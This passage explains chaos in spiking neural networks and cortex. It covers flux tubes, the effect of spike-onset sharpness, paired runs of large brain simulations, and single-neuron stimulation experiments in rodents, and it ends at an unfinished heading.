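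For 10,000 neurons with 1,000 connections each, a rate of 10 Hz and J₀ = 1, the radius is about 0.003. If the disturbance affects all neurons equally, each can be off by about 0.00003 of the distance from reset to threshold. Even the failure of a single connection to transmit one spike can cause divergence. Monteforte and Wolf found that the chance of divergence after such a failure doesn't depend on N or K. According to the formula, it is roughly ντ, or one in ten. A missing spike is equivalent to about 1,000 such failures at once, so divergence is practically certain.

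In ordinary chaos, measuring the initial state to more digits only postpones the failure of a forecast, but in a network with flux tubes, a forecast that starts in the right tube stays right indefinitely. If the forecaster's error is a thousandth of the tube's radius, the chance of starting in the wrong tube is about 0.1 per cent. In the example, that accuracy requires knowing each neuron's position to seven or eight decimal places, whereas the chaotic rate network required 217 places for a forecast of ten seconds. But the forecast stays right only while nothing disturbs the network, since one unforeseen spike ruins it within milliseconds.

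The tubes also explain why the 1996 model looked infinitely unstable and the leaky network looked stable. In a network of fixed size, a small enough disturbance always stays inside the tube. If the network grows without limit before the disturbance is made small, the tubes shrink to nothing and every disturbance leads out. Monteforte and Wolf (2012), in *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits*, infer from the shrinking radius that the entropy of the network's repertoire of state sequences grows as N ln(KN), slightly faster than the network size N.

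### How sharply a spike begins

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fires the instant it reaches the threshold. In a real neuron, the voltage first accelerates upwards by itself. The theta neuron, another standard model, includes this upswing:

τ dV/dt = V² + I(t)

Once V is large enough, the V² term makes it rise faster and faster until the neuron fires. Small differences in voltage grow during this rise. Networks of theta neurons therefore have positive Lyapunov exponents, and Monteforte and Wolf showed in 2010 that the chaos in these networks is extensive, as it is in rate networks.

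*Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024) connects the two cases with a neuron model in which the sharpness of spike onset, r, can be adjusted. Small differences shrink at the rate 1/τ near the resting voltage and grow at the rate r/τ near the threshold. The model is the theta neuron when r = 1 and approaches the leaky neuron when r is very large.

Making the neurons more unstable by raising r can make the network less chaotic. The largest Lyapunov exponent rises with r at first, peaks at a value of r proportional to √(Kντ/J₀), and then falls. The entropy rate falls throughout because the number of unstable directions drops sharply. A sharper spike amplifies differences faster, but its upswing is shorter, so fewer incoming spikes arrive during it.

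When r is low, many neurons contribute to the chaos at any moment. When r is high, the network is nearly stable most of the time, with short bursts of strong instability in a few neurons. Engelken and colleagues call these regimes dense and sparse chaos. They found this difference clearly between networks with r = 1.33 and r = 31.6, even though the largest exponent was about the same in both. The usual firing statistics hardly change with r, so an observer could not tell the two regimes apart using only firing rates and their irregularity.

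Above a critical sharpness r, the largest exponent reaches zero and flux tubes appear, narrow at first and wider as r increases. The critical value was about 203 in a network of 200 neurons with 100 connections each. It grows as √N, so it would be about 1,400 for 10,000 neurons. Models fitted to recordings from mouse and rat neurons give values of r between 10.5 and 22.6. If this theory applies to the cortex, its circuits are well inside the chaotic range, and the researchers place them in the regime of sparse chaos. Stable chaos then looks more like a property of the leaky model than of the cortex.

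### About one bit per spike

For networks of theta neurons, Monteforte and Wolf give the information loss as of the order of one bit per spike per neuron. The unit is easy to misread. They divide the entropy rate by the number of neurons and by the average firing rate, so the figure means about one bit for every spike that any neuron fires. For 10,000 neurons firing at 10 Hz, this gives

10,000 neurons × 10 spikes per second × 1 bit per spike = 100,000 bits per second

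This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Engelken and colleagues note that the loss per spike falls at high firing rates. The loss is also much lower for neurons with sharper spikes, and it is zero in a leaky integrate-and-fire network, which has no positive Lyapunov exponents.

Measurements in sensory cortex suggest that a spike carries about one bit of information about the stimulus. Monteforte and Wolf concluded that if chaos destroys information at a similar rate, precise spike patterns could represent a stimulus only briefly. They cite a study of the part of rat cortex that processes whisker movements, in which the first spike after a deflection carried 83 per cent of the information. However, their simulated neurons received constant input, while sensory input varies all the time, which weakens the argument.

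### Reliable spikes in a chaotic network

In rate networks, strong varying input can suppress chaos altogether. But *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (Lajoie, Lin and Shea-Brown, 2012) found that chaos in a balanced spiking network persisted under both weak and strong input, though periods of highly reliable firing often occurred alongside unreliable activity.

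In *Encoding in Balanced Networks*, Lajoie, Lin and colleagues (2016) simulated networks of theta neurons in which each neuron received its own fluctuating signal. They replayed the same signals 100 times, starting from a random state each time. Positive Lyapunov exponents confirmed that the network was chaotic, yet most of the moments when a neuron tended to fire recurred reliably from trial to trial.

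The signals alone don't explain this reliability, as their fluctuations were only about 1.1 times as strong as those in the input from the rest of the network. Replacing the spikes from other neurons with random spikes at the same average rates reduced reliability considerably. In the intact network, many of the neurons that send spikes to a given cell also fire reliably, so part of the cell's input from the network is the same on every trial too.

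A given input confines the network to a small, constantly moving region of its state space. This region has far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Chaos keeps runs with different starting states apart within it, but their differences only sometimes affect whether a particular neuron fires. A forecaster who knows the input but not the starting state can therefore predict many individual spikes, but not the complete trajectory.

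*Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* (Lajoie, Thivierge and Shea-Brown, 2014) uses a network's positive Lyapunov exponents to calculate an upper limit on how variable its spike patterns can be. The sum of these exponents gives the limit because different spike patterns require different network states. A typical cell, observed alone, showed about 1.4 bits of variability per spike, compared with 4.6 for completely random firing at the same rate. For the whole network, the upper limit was at least ten times lower than the sum over its cells, or at most about 0.14 bits per spike. A network of 10,000 neurons firing at 10 Hz would therefore produce at most about 14,000 bits of variability per second.

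This would be hard to detect by measuring pairs of neurons, because the dependencies are weak within each pair and add up across hundreds of neurons. The correlation between two neurons averaged about 10⁻⁵ over time, and treating a pair as independent changed its estimated variability by about one per cent.

The limit on variability also depends on the kind of input. When the researchers reduced the fluctuations in the input and raised its average level to keep the firing rate the same, the limit rose almost tenfold. It was highest when the input was constant, which was the condition used for the estimate of one bit per spike.

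The remaining reliability is enough to tell similar inputs apart. The 2016 study tested two inputs that were identical for 90 per cent of the neurons. After training on 50 trials of each input, a simple decoder sensitive to spike timing classified about 90 per cent of new trials correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So chaos in a spiking network doesn't rule out a code based on precise spike patterns, at least when the input varies strongly enough.

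### What depends on the neuron model

Whether a long forecast is possible depends on the neuron model. In networks of theta neurons, every error in the starting state eventually grows, whereas networks of leaky neurons can be forecast indefinitely from a starting state known to finite precision. Experimenters can't distinguish the two by their irregular firing, because the balance of excitation and inhibition produces it in both. Removing a spike doesn't distinguish them either, because a single missing spike can make a run diverge from the original in both.

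The connections also affect how chaotic a network is. The stable networks described above rely mainly on inhibition. When Engelken and colleagues made the excitatory connections strong enough, the network stayed chaotic however sharply its spikes began. In a model of a cortical column with 77,169 neurons, about 285 million synapses and realistic connection probabilities between its layers, they found that sharper spike onset again reduced the entropy rate. In separate networks, giving small groups of neurons realistic wiring patterns changed the largest exponent, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension by a factor of about three, less than the effect of spike onset.

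A map of every connection in a brain circuit and its strength would therefore not be enough to tell whether the circuit is chaotic, or how chaotic it is. One would also need to know how each neuron starts a spike. The simulations behind these results treat each neuron as a single point and leave out random failures at synapses. The flux-tube and spike-onset models also assume that spikes reach their targets without delay.

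## Paired simulations of brain circuits

Detailed brain simulations include branching neurons, transmission delays and unreliable synapses (the contacts through which one neuron affects another). The theories above do not cover these details, but experimenters can still measure a simulation's sensitivity directly. They run the simulation for a while, save the value of every variable, and resume twice from that state with a single known difference between the two runs, such as one extra spike. These are called paired runs. If everything else is identical, any later disagreement between them must come from that difference.

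Two further comparisons help to interpret the result. Two resumed runs with no added difference should agree to the last digit, since otherwise rounding alone might separate them. The distance between runs from unrelated starting states shows how far apart a pair will be once it has separated completely. In a simulation with noise, the two runs also need the same random seed, unless the experimenter wants the noise to be the difference.

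### One extra spike among a million neurons

*Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) reports paired runs of a simulated network with one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. The network represents the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes sensory signals to the cortex. Its long-range connections came from a scan of a human brain, its local wiring from cat visual cortex, and the firing patterns of its individual neurons from rats.

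They wanted to run the network without noise, but at first it fell silent within seconds. So for 30 simulated minutes they made every synapse release transmitter at random about once a second. Meanwhile, a learning rule adjusted the synapses according to the order in which the connected neurons fired. After that, the network stayed active with the random release switched off. They ran it that way for another 30 minutes and used the final state as the starting point for most of their experiments.

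Researchers ran a simulation twice from the same state, adding one spike to a single excitatory neuron in the frontal cortex in one of the runs. The added spike led to extra and missing spikes in other neurons, and eventually changed the activity of every neuron. The researchers measured the separation by comparing the total electrical activity of the cortex in the two runs, which took an average of 400 milliseconds to differ by one standard deviation. Most neurons fired two or three times a second, so the whole network fired roughly a million spikes in that time.

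Removing a spike had the same effect, and the type and location of the neuron made no significant difference. The runs separated sooner in larger networks, although Izhikevich and Edelman did not study this in detail. They also tried a smaller disturbance, a single synaptic input that slightly raised the voltage of one neuron. This input often had no effect on the neuron or the network, and when it did, the effect took longer to spread.

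They describe the sensitivity to one spike as the hallmark of chaos, but the leaky networks with flux tubes would have shown the same sensitivity. Some synaptic inputs had no effect, which might suggest that this network also has something like flux tubes, but testing this would require measurements with much smaller disturbances.

Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret the result. It could mean that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and only statistical patterns of firing are worth studying, or that every spike of every neuron helps to determine the state of the brain. To support the second interpretation, they cite experiments in which people could detect the stimulation of a single touch fibre and in which stimulating single neurons affected the behaviour of rats. The two interpretations are compatible, since a spike can change everything that follows even if nobody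 can predict how.

### How quickly the difference spreads

Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, compared two runs of a simulation, one with an extra spike in the primary visual cortex, and measured when the effect of that spike first reached each part of the cortex. Their network has 3.47 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. It represents each of the 34 areas in one hemisphere by a column with a surface of one square millimetre. Random input replaces the rest of the brain. Both runs used the same random numbers, so any difference between them came from the extra spike.

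The researchers divided each area into populations of similar neurons and counted each population's spikes in intervals of 0.1 milliseconds. In every area, a population's spike count changed in less than 50 milliseconds. The average was 29 milliseconds when connections within and between areas were equally strong, and 25 milliseconds with stronger connections between areas, which matched human recordings better. These times are close to the delays along the quickest routes through the network, where at most five steps separate any two populations.

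This is compatible with the 400 milliseconds in the older simulation because Pronold and colleagues recorded the first changed spike in each area, whereas Izhikevich and Edelman waited for a substantial change in the activity of the whole cortex. A single changed spike may not be noticeable in the total activity of an area. Converting either time into a Lyapunov exponent would require knowing how the difference grew during that time.

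### A circuit with unreliable synapses

In a real brain, a spike that arrives at a synapse often has no effect because the synapse fails to release transmitter. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) includes such failures in a model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The model also includes spontaneous release of transmitter, random opening and closing of ion channels in 1,137 neurons, and a weak noisy current into every neuron.

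They first left all the noise on and resumed the simulation twice from each of 40 saved states, with different seeds. To track the separation, they took the difference between a neuron's voltages in the two runs, V₁ − V₂, and calculated its root-mean-square value over short time windows:

RMSD(t) = √⟨(V₁ − V₂)²⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over one window. They then averaged RMSD over all neurons and saved states and compared it with its value for unrelated runs, RMSD∞. The similarity of a pair is

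s(t) = 1 − RMSD(t)/RMSD∞

The similarity between paired runs starts at one and falls to zero when they differ as much as two unrelated runs. The voltage difference passed half its final value within 20 milliseconds. Over the first 40 milliseconds, the similarity fell roughly as e^(−t/22.7), with t in milliseconds, although the rate changed over time. Some similarity remained detectable for about 400 milliseconds.

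This limit on forecasting differs from the one in a deterministic network. Suppose a forecaster has an exact copy of the circuit and knows its complete starting state, but does not know which synapses will fail. The forecast is like the second run of a pair, and after 20 milliseconds its voltage errors are more than half as large as those of an unrelated run. Measuring the starting state more precisely cannot help, because the forecaster already knows it perfectly.

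The number of spikes a neuron fires is easier to predict than their exact times. If spikes occurred completely at random, the variance of a neuron's spike count would equal its mean. In most of the simulated neurons, the variance was far lower, especially in those that fired often. Nolte and colleagues suggest that neurons and synapses adapt to recent activity, which keeps the counts steady even though the spike times vary.

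The rate of separation also hardly depended on the size of the circuit. When the researchers surrounded the circuit with six similar ones, for a total of about 220,000 neurons, separation was noticeably faster only in the neurons near its edge. Izhikevich and Edelman had seen faster separation in larger networks, but their disturbance started in one neuron and had to spread. Size may have mattered less here because synaptic noise disturbs every neuron from the start.

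### Separating noise from amplification

These runs show the combined effect of noise and the network. To study the network alone, Nolte and colleagues gave both runs the same random numbers and added one extra spike to one of them. The runs still separated rapidly, though more slowly than with different random numbers, and ended up almost as far apart.

An extra spike in one run also changes the noise, so the two runs no longer differ only by that spike. Each synapse takes the next random number from its own sequence whenever a spike arrives. The extra spike uses up one number, so the next spike gets a different number and may succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Some of the separation between the runs could therefore come from how the program assigns random numbers. The researchers repeated the test with synapses that respond without randomness, and the runs separated in a similar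 way, so the assignment of random numbers was not the main cause.

They also tried a far smaller disturbance, injecting a current of one picoampere into every neuron for a tenth of a millisecond. On average, this directly changed the spike times of 108 neurons, and most of the affected spikes moved by less than 0.05 milliseconds, but the runs still separated fully in the end.

Nolte and colleagues call the circuit chaotic because small disturbances lead to completely different activity. But even the result with the tiny pulse does not rule out flux tubes, because the pulse added or removed spikes in about three neurons. The first of these changes typically came after a quarter of a second.

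To study noise without amplification, the researchers recorded all the spikes in one run and then disconnected the neurons from one another. Each neuron again received the spikes that its neighbours had sent in the recording, at exactly the same times. Its own spikes no longer affected anything, so a difference in one neuron could not spread to others. Nolte and colleagues call this a decoupled replay, although the noise at the synapses can differ from the recorded run. Combining the two kinds of experiment gives four cases:

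| Difference between the runs | Neurons connected | Neurons disconnected, with recorded input |
|---|---|---|
| Different noise throughout | Rapid and full separation | Rapid but smaller separation |
| Same noise, one extra spike | Slower separation, to almost the same extent | Small difference that soon fades |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence for amplification, because the effect of an extra spike grows only when the neurons can pass it on. In the top row, noise makes the voltages differ quickly even without amplification, but the network makes the final difference larger. So in this model, noise largely determines how fast the runs separate, and the connections allow even a brief disturbance to separate them fully.

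Synapses contributed most of the noise. With synaptic failures as the only source, the runs separated almost as fast as with all sources together, while they separated much more slowly with channel noise or the noisy current alone. The researchers estimated that any other source would have to move a neuron's voltage by about one millivolt to make the runs separate faster.

### Reliable spikes from a weak input

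So far the circuit had received no sensory signal. Nolte and colleagues then gave it spike trains that other researchers had recorded in the thalamus of anaesthetised rats while moving the rats' whiskers. Every run received the same spike trains, but the synapses remained noisy. Many neurons now fired at nearly the same times in every run, and for a small group the times were almost identical.

The circuit was still chaotic with the stimulus on. When the researchers resumed the same run twice during the stimulus, with different noise each time, the correlation between the voltages in the two runs fell about as fast as it had without a stimulus. But it fell to a higher level, because even runs from unrelated starting states now resembled each other. That level varied between about 0.1 and 0.4 during the stimulus. The input therefore makes part of the activity predictable without making the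 effect of the starting state last longer. The theta-neuron networks of Lajoie and colleagues behaved similarly, but they had no synaptic noise and received stronger input.

In the simulated circuit, the thalamus supplied only 7 per cent of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, and a smaller share in the layers below. To test whether these few connections were enough to make the neurons respond reliably, the researchers combined the thalamic input with cortical input recorded in a run without a stimulus. Only the neurons close to the thalamic synapses became more reliable, and only a small group in layer 4 was about as reliable as in the connected network. The cortical connections that amplify noise must therefore also pass on and strengthen the reliable response.

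In a detailed model of rat cortex, Egas Santander, Pokorny and colleagues found that densely interconnected groups of neurons made spikes more reliable across the whole network (*Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*, 2024).

Reliability also depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Nolte and colleagues changed this balance by adjusting the calcium concentration around the neurons, which affects excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. Reliability rose sharply as the concentration approached 1.25 millimolar, the level at which the model best reproduced activity in living animals. Above that level, the circuit produced all-or-nothing bursts and could no longer distinguish stimuli well.

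Nolte and colleagues describe the spike times as reliable to the millisecond, but their reliability score is less strict. They blur each spike with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 5 milliseconds, so a neuron that fires a single spike 5 milliseconds late in the second run still scores 0.78 out of 1. The result is also an upper bound, because input from the thalamus would vary from trial to trial in a living animal.

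Riquelme, Hemberger and colleagues (2023) found in *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* that a single spike can also have repeatable effects. They simulated 100,000 neurons of turtle cortex and made one neuron fire 100 times at intervals of 400 milliseconds. In 94.6 per cent of 6,000 such simulations, some other neurons reliably fired more often after that neuron's spikes, and they tended to fire in the same order. The sequences followed rare strong connections, and each excitatory neuron had about two of these.

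These simulations were repeated trials in a noisy network rather than paired runs, and the network's neurons rarely fired. The number of responding neurons peaked when neurons fired less than once every two minutes on average, and fell slowly at higher rates. The sequences often lasted more than 150 milliseconds. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict some of the immediate effects of a spike in such a network, even if the later ones are unpredictable.

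### How far the models can be trusted

All these times come from particular models, and researchers had to fill many gaps in the data to build them. Izhikevich and Edelman gave each neuron fewer than 500 synapses on average, compared with about 12,000 in the model of Pronold and colleagues. When a network has fewer synapses, they usually have to be stronger to keep it active, which could exaggerate the effect of one spike on each neuron it reaches. But each spike also reaches fewer neurons, so the net error could be in either direction.

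The later model has full local densities of neurons and synapses, but it relies on data from other species for which layers the long-range connections link. Some of its populations are almost silent and others fire unrealistically fast. It also uses leaky neurons, and Engelken and colleagues found that the choice of neuron type affects how chaotic a network is.

Nolte and colleagues used an algorithm to predict their circuit's wiring, and their data came from two-week-old rats. They left out direct electrical contacts between neurons and most channel noise. In their main simulations, each synapse could release at most one packet of transmitter at a time. If real synapses release several packets at once, their effects vary less, and the 20-millisecond figure could be too low.

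A newer version of the model, described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), allows such multiple releases and has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. It reproduced to the millisecond the timing of average responses to simple stimuli in different layers of the cortex. But the researchers had to generalise from mice to rats and from adult to young animals, and they fitted ten parameters to represent input from missing parts of the brain. Paired runs of this model would be a good test of the 20-millisecond figure.

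Simulations are usually compared by their average responses, but a model can produce accurate averages without having the right sensitivity. *Constructive community race* (2025) recommends averaging over at least ten seeds for one widely used model of a cortical circuit. Checking whether the model's sensitivity is right would require disturbing living cortex, where nobody can save the state of every neuron and restart from it.

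## Living brains compared with their simulations

Experimenters cannot restart a living brain from the same state twice. Max Nolte, who led the simulations of rat cortex with unreliable synapses, explained in EPFL's *Brain finds order amidst chaos* that nobody can yet monitor the thousands of inputs a neuron receives from across the brain, or switch the sources of noise on and off. He said a signal can have as little as a 10 per cent chance of crossing a synapse between two pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex.

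Experimenters instead repeat a disturbance many times. They make a neuron fire, record its neighbours, and compare the neighbours' average activity with their average just before the disturbance or on trials without it. Every trial starts from a different, unknown state, so the comparison shows only effects that are consistent across trials. If an added spike makes a neighbour fire on one trial and stops it from firing on the next, the spike has changed both trials but the average stays the same. Repeated trials therefore miss much of the divergence that paired runs would show.

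Even the recurring effects are hard to detect. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, calculated how many trials such an experiment needs. If the stimulation shifts a neighbouring neuron's firing by a tenth of its usual trial-to-trial variation, the experiment needs 386 trials for a 50% chance of detecting the shift. If the shift is half as large, it needs 1,538.

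### Twenty-eight extra spikes

The best-known estimate of sensitivity in a living brain comes from rat barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimates, from recordings of the voltage inside neurons there, that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 more in the cells it connects to. These spikes could not be counted directly because a pipette records from one cell at a time. The number was instead calculated from the chance that one extra input makes a cell fire and the number of cells that receive that input. For example, if a neuron contacts 1,500 others, 28 extra spikes correspond to a chance of just under 2 per cent for each. In a separate test, a single spike measurably raised the firing rate of the local network.

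If each of those spikes caused another 28, one spike would lead to about 22,000 in three steps. Activity in rat cortex doesn't grow this way. Some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons, which suppress spikes elsewhere, so total activity can stay steady while more and more individual spikes change. The result also doesn't establish chaos in the strict sense, since leaky networks with flux tubes amplify an extra spike too without being chaotic in that sense.

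London and colleagues inferred from the amplification that the cortex must be very noisy. Chance events such as synaptic failures keep adding and removing spikes, and each change spreads, so every neuron constantly receives the effects of changes elsewhere. The researchers calculated that this makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts regardless of the stimulus. A message that depends on exact spike times would have to remain readable despite this variation.

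They saw two ways for the brain to compute reliably under such conditions. It could use a rate code, which depends only on the number of spikes over some period or across many cells, or it could produce voltage jumps large and fast enough to override the noise, as when a whole group of neurons fires together. Such jumps were very rare in their recordings, so they favoured the rate code.

### Precise responses to touch

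Five years later, recordings from the same part of the cortex in mice gave a very different impression. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) trained mice to locate a pole with a single whisker, and filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames per second while recording from individual neurons. In layer 4, which receives touch signals from the thalamus, about 71 per cent of the spikes occurred in short windows after each touch. These windows covered only 15 per cent of the time the mice spent exploring.

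The researchers measured variability with the Fano factor, the variance of a spike count divided by its mean, which is 1 for completely random spikes. Over whole trials it averaged 6.57, which made the neurons look extremely erratic. In 10-millisecond windows after a touch, it fell to 0.73, and when the researchers compared only touches of similar speed and force, it fell to 0.54. These last two figures are slightly too low, because the researchers took the lowest value from several overlapping windows for each cell. Even so, most of the apparent noise clearly came from the mouse moving its whisker differently on each trial.

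Hires and colleagues describe the responses as close to the theoretical minimum of variance and almost noiseless. The minimum needs some care, though. If a neuron fires either once or not at all after a touch, and fires with probability p, then the mean count is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The Fano factor is therefore

p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p

If a neuron fires at most once per touch, with probability p, its Fano factor (the variance of its spike count divided by the mean) is 1 − p, the lowest value possible for a mean count of p. A neuron that fires once on half of all touches therefore reaches the minimum of 0.5, even if it fires at random. A Fano factor at the minimum shows that the neuron never fires more than once per touch, but an observer may still be unable to predict whether it will fire after the next one.

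The timing of the spikes is stronger evidence against a pure rate code. The researchers built artificial populations from the recorded spike trains and found that 15 neurons, out of roughly 1,600 in that part of layer 4, were enough to detect 95 per cent of touches within 10 milliseconds. With 200 neurons, a decoder could estimate the time since a touch began to within about half a millisecond. So the noise that London and colleagues inferred doesn't prevent precise timing in cells that receive a sharp, strong input.

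One would also most expect spikes to be predictable in layer 4, because its only major long-range input comes from the thalamus and each touch probably triggers rapid inhibition that cuts the response short. In layer 5, where neurons receive many kinds of input, only 24 per cent of spikes followed touches. Hires and colleagues suggest that layer 5 spikes might also be predictable if all the inputs could be recorded at once. That may be true, but without such recordings a chaotic network would look just as irregular. The simulated cortex of Nolte and colleagues was chaotic but still responded reliably to input from the thalamus, which shows that the two findings from barrel cortex are compatible.

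### A single neuron that a rat can detect

If the cortex amplifies single spikes, an animal might notice the activity of a single neuron. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when a weak current activated many neurons in barrel cortex. They then made only one neuron fire a short burst of spikes. The rats responded significantly more often than on trials without stimulation, but on average the burst produced a response in only 5 per cent of trials. Stimulating inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable effects than stimulating excitatory ones.

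A rate code could explain why the rats reacted to one cell among millions if some neurons count for more than others. The burst greatly raised that cell's firing rate, with about 14 spikes in roughly a fifth of a second, or 70 spikes per second, in an area where many neurons fire about once a second. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) found evidence that some neurons do count for more, as strong activity in a single neuron that was highly sensitive to whisker touch could improve detection.

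The brain seems to do more than add up spikes to detect the burst. In later experiments, the rats were much more likely to respond when the current was irregular, while the intensity of the stimulation had only a weak effect and its duration had none. Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021), in *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, tried to reproduce this with a simulation of 2,600 neurons, about as many as lie within 0.2 millimetres of a stimulated cell. A detector that compared the network's activity with its value a moment earlier matched the rats' responses in several respects, but one that added up the activity failed to match them.

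A network this sensitive also has to avoid reacting to its own random fluctuations. In *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*, Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga (2013) simulated networks of 2,000 simple on-off neurons. Activity was more stable when neurons with many incoming connections had few outgoing ones, and vice versa, yet the network remained just as sensitive to outside stimulation. It is still a hypothesis that barrel cortex is wired this way.

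### Making neurons fire with light

In newer experiments, researchers genetically modify neurons so that a laser can make them fire and a fluorescent dye shows when they do. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) stimulated single neurons in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice, usually 100 to 150 times each. Most stimulations added between one and seven spikes. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the recorded neighbours fired more and fewer than 1 per cent fired less.

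The number of spikes in the responding neighbours grew roughly as the 0.3 power of the number in the stimulated neuron, so doubling the stimulated neuron's spikes increased the neighbours' by about a fifth. A machine-learning program could often use the neighbours' activity to identify which of up to ten neurons the laser had hit. A small disturbance therefore leaves a recognisable trace for a short time, even though the neighbours' spike counts remained as variable as before. Ribeiro and colleagues think the cortex operates near a critical point, a boundary between activity that dies out and activity that grows. Their simulations of such a network behaved similarly, though other kinds of network might too.

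Khoury, Ferrone and Runyan (2025), in *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex*, found more suppression. They stimulated single excitatory neurons in mice that could run on a treadmill and measured the effect on every other recorded neuron. Excluding one class of inhibitory cells, they classed 7.7 per cent of the pairs in auditory cortex as positively influenced and 1.8 per cent as negatively influenced. Excitation was concentrated near the stimulated neuron, while suppression was more widely spread. In parietal cortex, which combines information from several senses, the excited zone was wider and the suppressed zone narrower.

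Preliminary results by Knauer and Stüttgen from two anaesthetised rats suggest that the overall effect is suppression. Of 630 recorded units, 20 fired more while a nearby neuron was stimulated and 30 fired less, but chance alone would produce about 31 apparent changes in total. The experiments differ in species, brain area, wakefulness and statistical threshold, so it is hard to say why their results conflict. In all of them, most neighbours showed no detectable average response to one neuron. In paired simulations, however, an extra spike eventually changed the activity of every neuron. The two findings are consistent because averaging hides changes that differ from trial to trial.

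Part of this variation depends on what the animal is doing. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (2025) cites evidence that the effects of stimulation can fade over repeated trials and even reverse in a different behavioural state. The interface it describes uses the recorded activity to determine when to stimulate. An experimenter could therefore wait for a particular pattern to return before stimulating, which is the closest substitute so far for restarting a simulation from a saved state. It is still a poor substitute, because the unrecorded neurons will be in a different state, and in a chaotic network even one unknown unit soon makes forecasts inaccurate.

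Following a disturbance across the brain is even harder. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026), researchers stimulated groups of neurons in one visual area and found that other neurons, some of them millimetres away, became more or less active. Their microscope covered more than seven other areas but took only three images per second. In Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation, two runs diverged in little more than the third of a second between images.

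### The search for chaos in recordings

Before these methods existed, researchers tried to find chaos in recordings of undisturbed brains. In 1985, Agnessa Babloyantz and colleagues reported signs of it in sleeping people's electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Reports on epileptic seizures and other brain states followed.

The usual method turned one signal into a path through a space of several dimensions by using its present value and its values at several earlier moments as coordinates. Researchers then counted what fraction of pairs of points on this path lay closer together than a distance r. For small r, this fraction C grows as

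C(r) ∝ r^D

where D is the correlation dimension. If a system with few variables produced the signal, D should settle at a fixed value as one adds more coordinates. If the signal is pure noise without any memory, D should keep rising. The sleep recordings gave values of about four to five, and a seizure gave about two, which suggested that a few variables governed the activity of billions of neurons.

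But most random signals have some memory, and in 1989 Alfred Osborne and Antonello Provenzale showed that certain slowly varying ones also give a low, fixed D. James Theiler and colleagues proposed the surrogate-data test as a remedy in 1992. It splits a recording into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds the waves back together. The surrogate keeps the recording's strength at every frequency, but not any deterministic rule that produced the recording. If the surrogates give about the same D as the recording, D is not evidence of chaos. When Theiler and Paul Rapp re-examined EEG recordings in 1996, they found no good evidence of chaos with few dimensions.

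This result is little evidence for or against the kind of chaos that theory predicts for large networks. The attractor of a random rate network with 10,000 units can have up to about 1,000 dimensions. A rule of thumb from Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle is that measuring a dimension D requires at least 10^(D/2) data points, which is 10⁵⁰⁰ for an attractor with 1,000 dimensions. The surrogate-data tests therefore refuted a simple picture of the brain but left open whether its activity is sensitive to tiny disturbances.

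### What a simulation can remove

Five sources of uncertainty prevent anyone from forecasting the detailed activity of a living brain, and a simulation can do without each of them:

| Source of uncertainty | Living brain | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Instruments reach a small share of the neurons and almost none of the synapses | The program can save every variable |
| Parameters | They differ from cell to cell, and most are unknown | They are known exactly, even if they are wrong for the brain |
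| Molecular noise | Synapses and ion channels behave partly at random | The noise is absent, or a seed makes it repeatable |
| Input | The body and the rest of the brain send signals that nobody fully controls | The researcher chooses the input or leaves it out |
| Connections | Their strengths change with use, even between trials | They can stay fixed |

Theorists' random rate networks have none of these uncertainties, because their equations contain no noise, input or learning, but the networks can still be chaotic. The five sources of uncertainty mean that any forecast of the brain starts with errors. If the brain is chaotic, those errors would grow however small they were at the start.

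The largest remaining error limits how far ahead we can predict a living brain, so measuring the brain's state more precisely may barely help while synaptic noise remains.

Knowing a circuit's input can make part of its activity predictable. Hires and colleagues could explain much of the apparent noise in their experiment by filming the whisker. But most inputs to the cortex come from other neurons. *Active filtering*, a review of circuits in sensory cortex, points out that a change in one neuron's firing also affects its neighbours, which makes it hard to tell whether a response comes from outside the circuit or from within it.

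Learning also makes trials harder to repeat, because the experiment itself may alter the brain. Khoury and colleagues varied the order in which they stimulated neurons to avoid strengthening particular connections. An animal keeps whatever changes earlier trials caused, but a program simulating a brain that learns can restore the synapse strengths along with the rest of the state.

### What wiring diagrams and trained models predict

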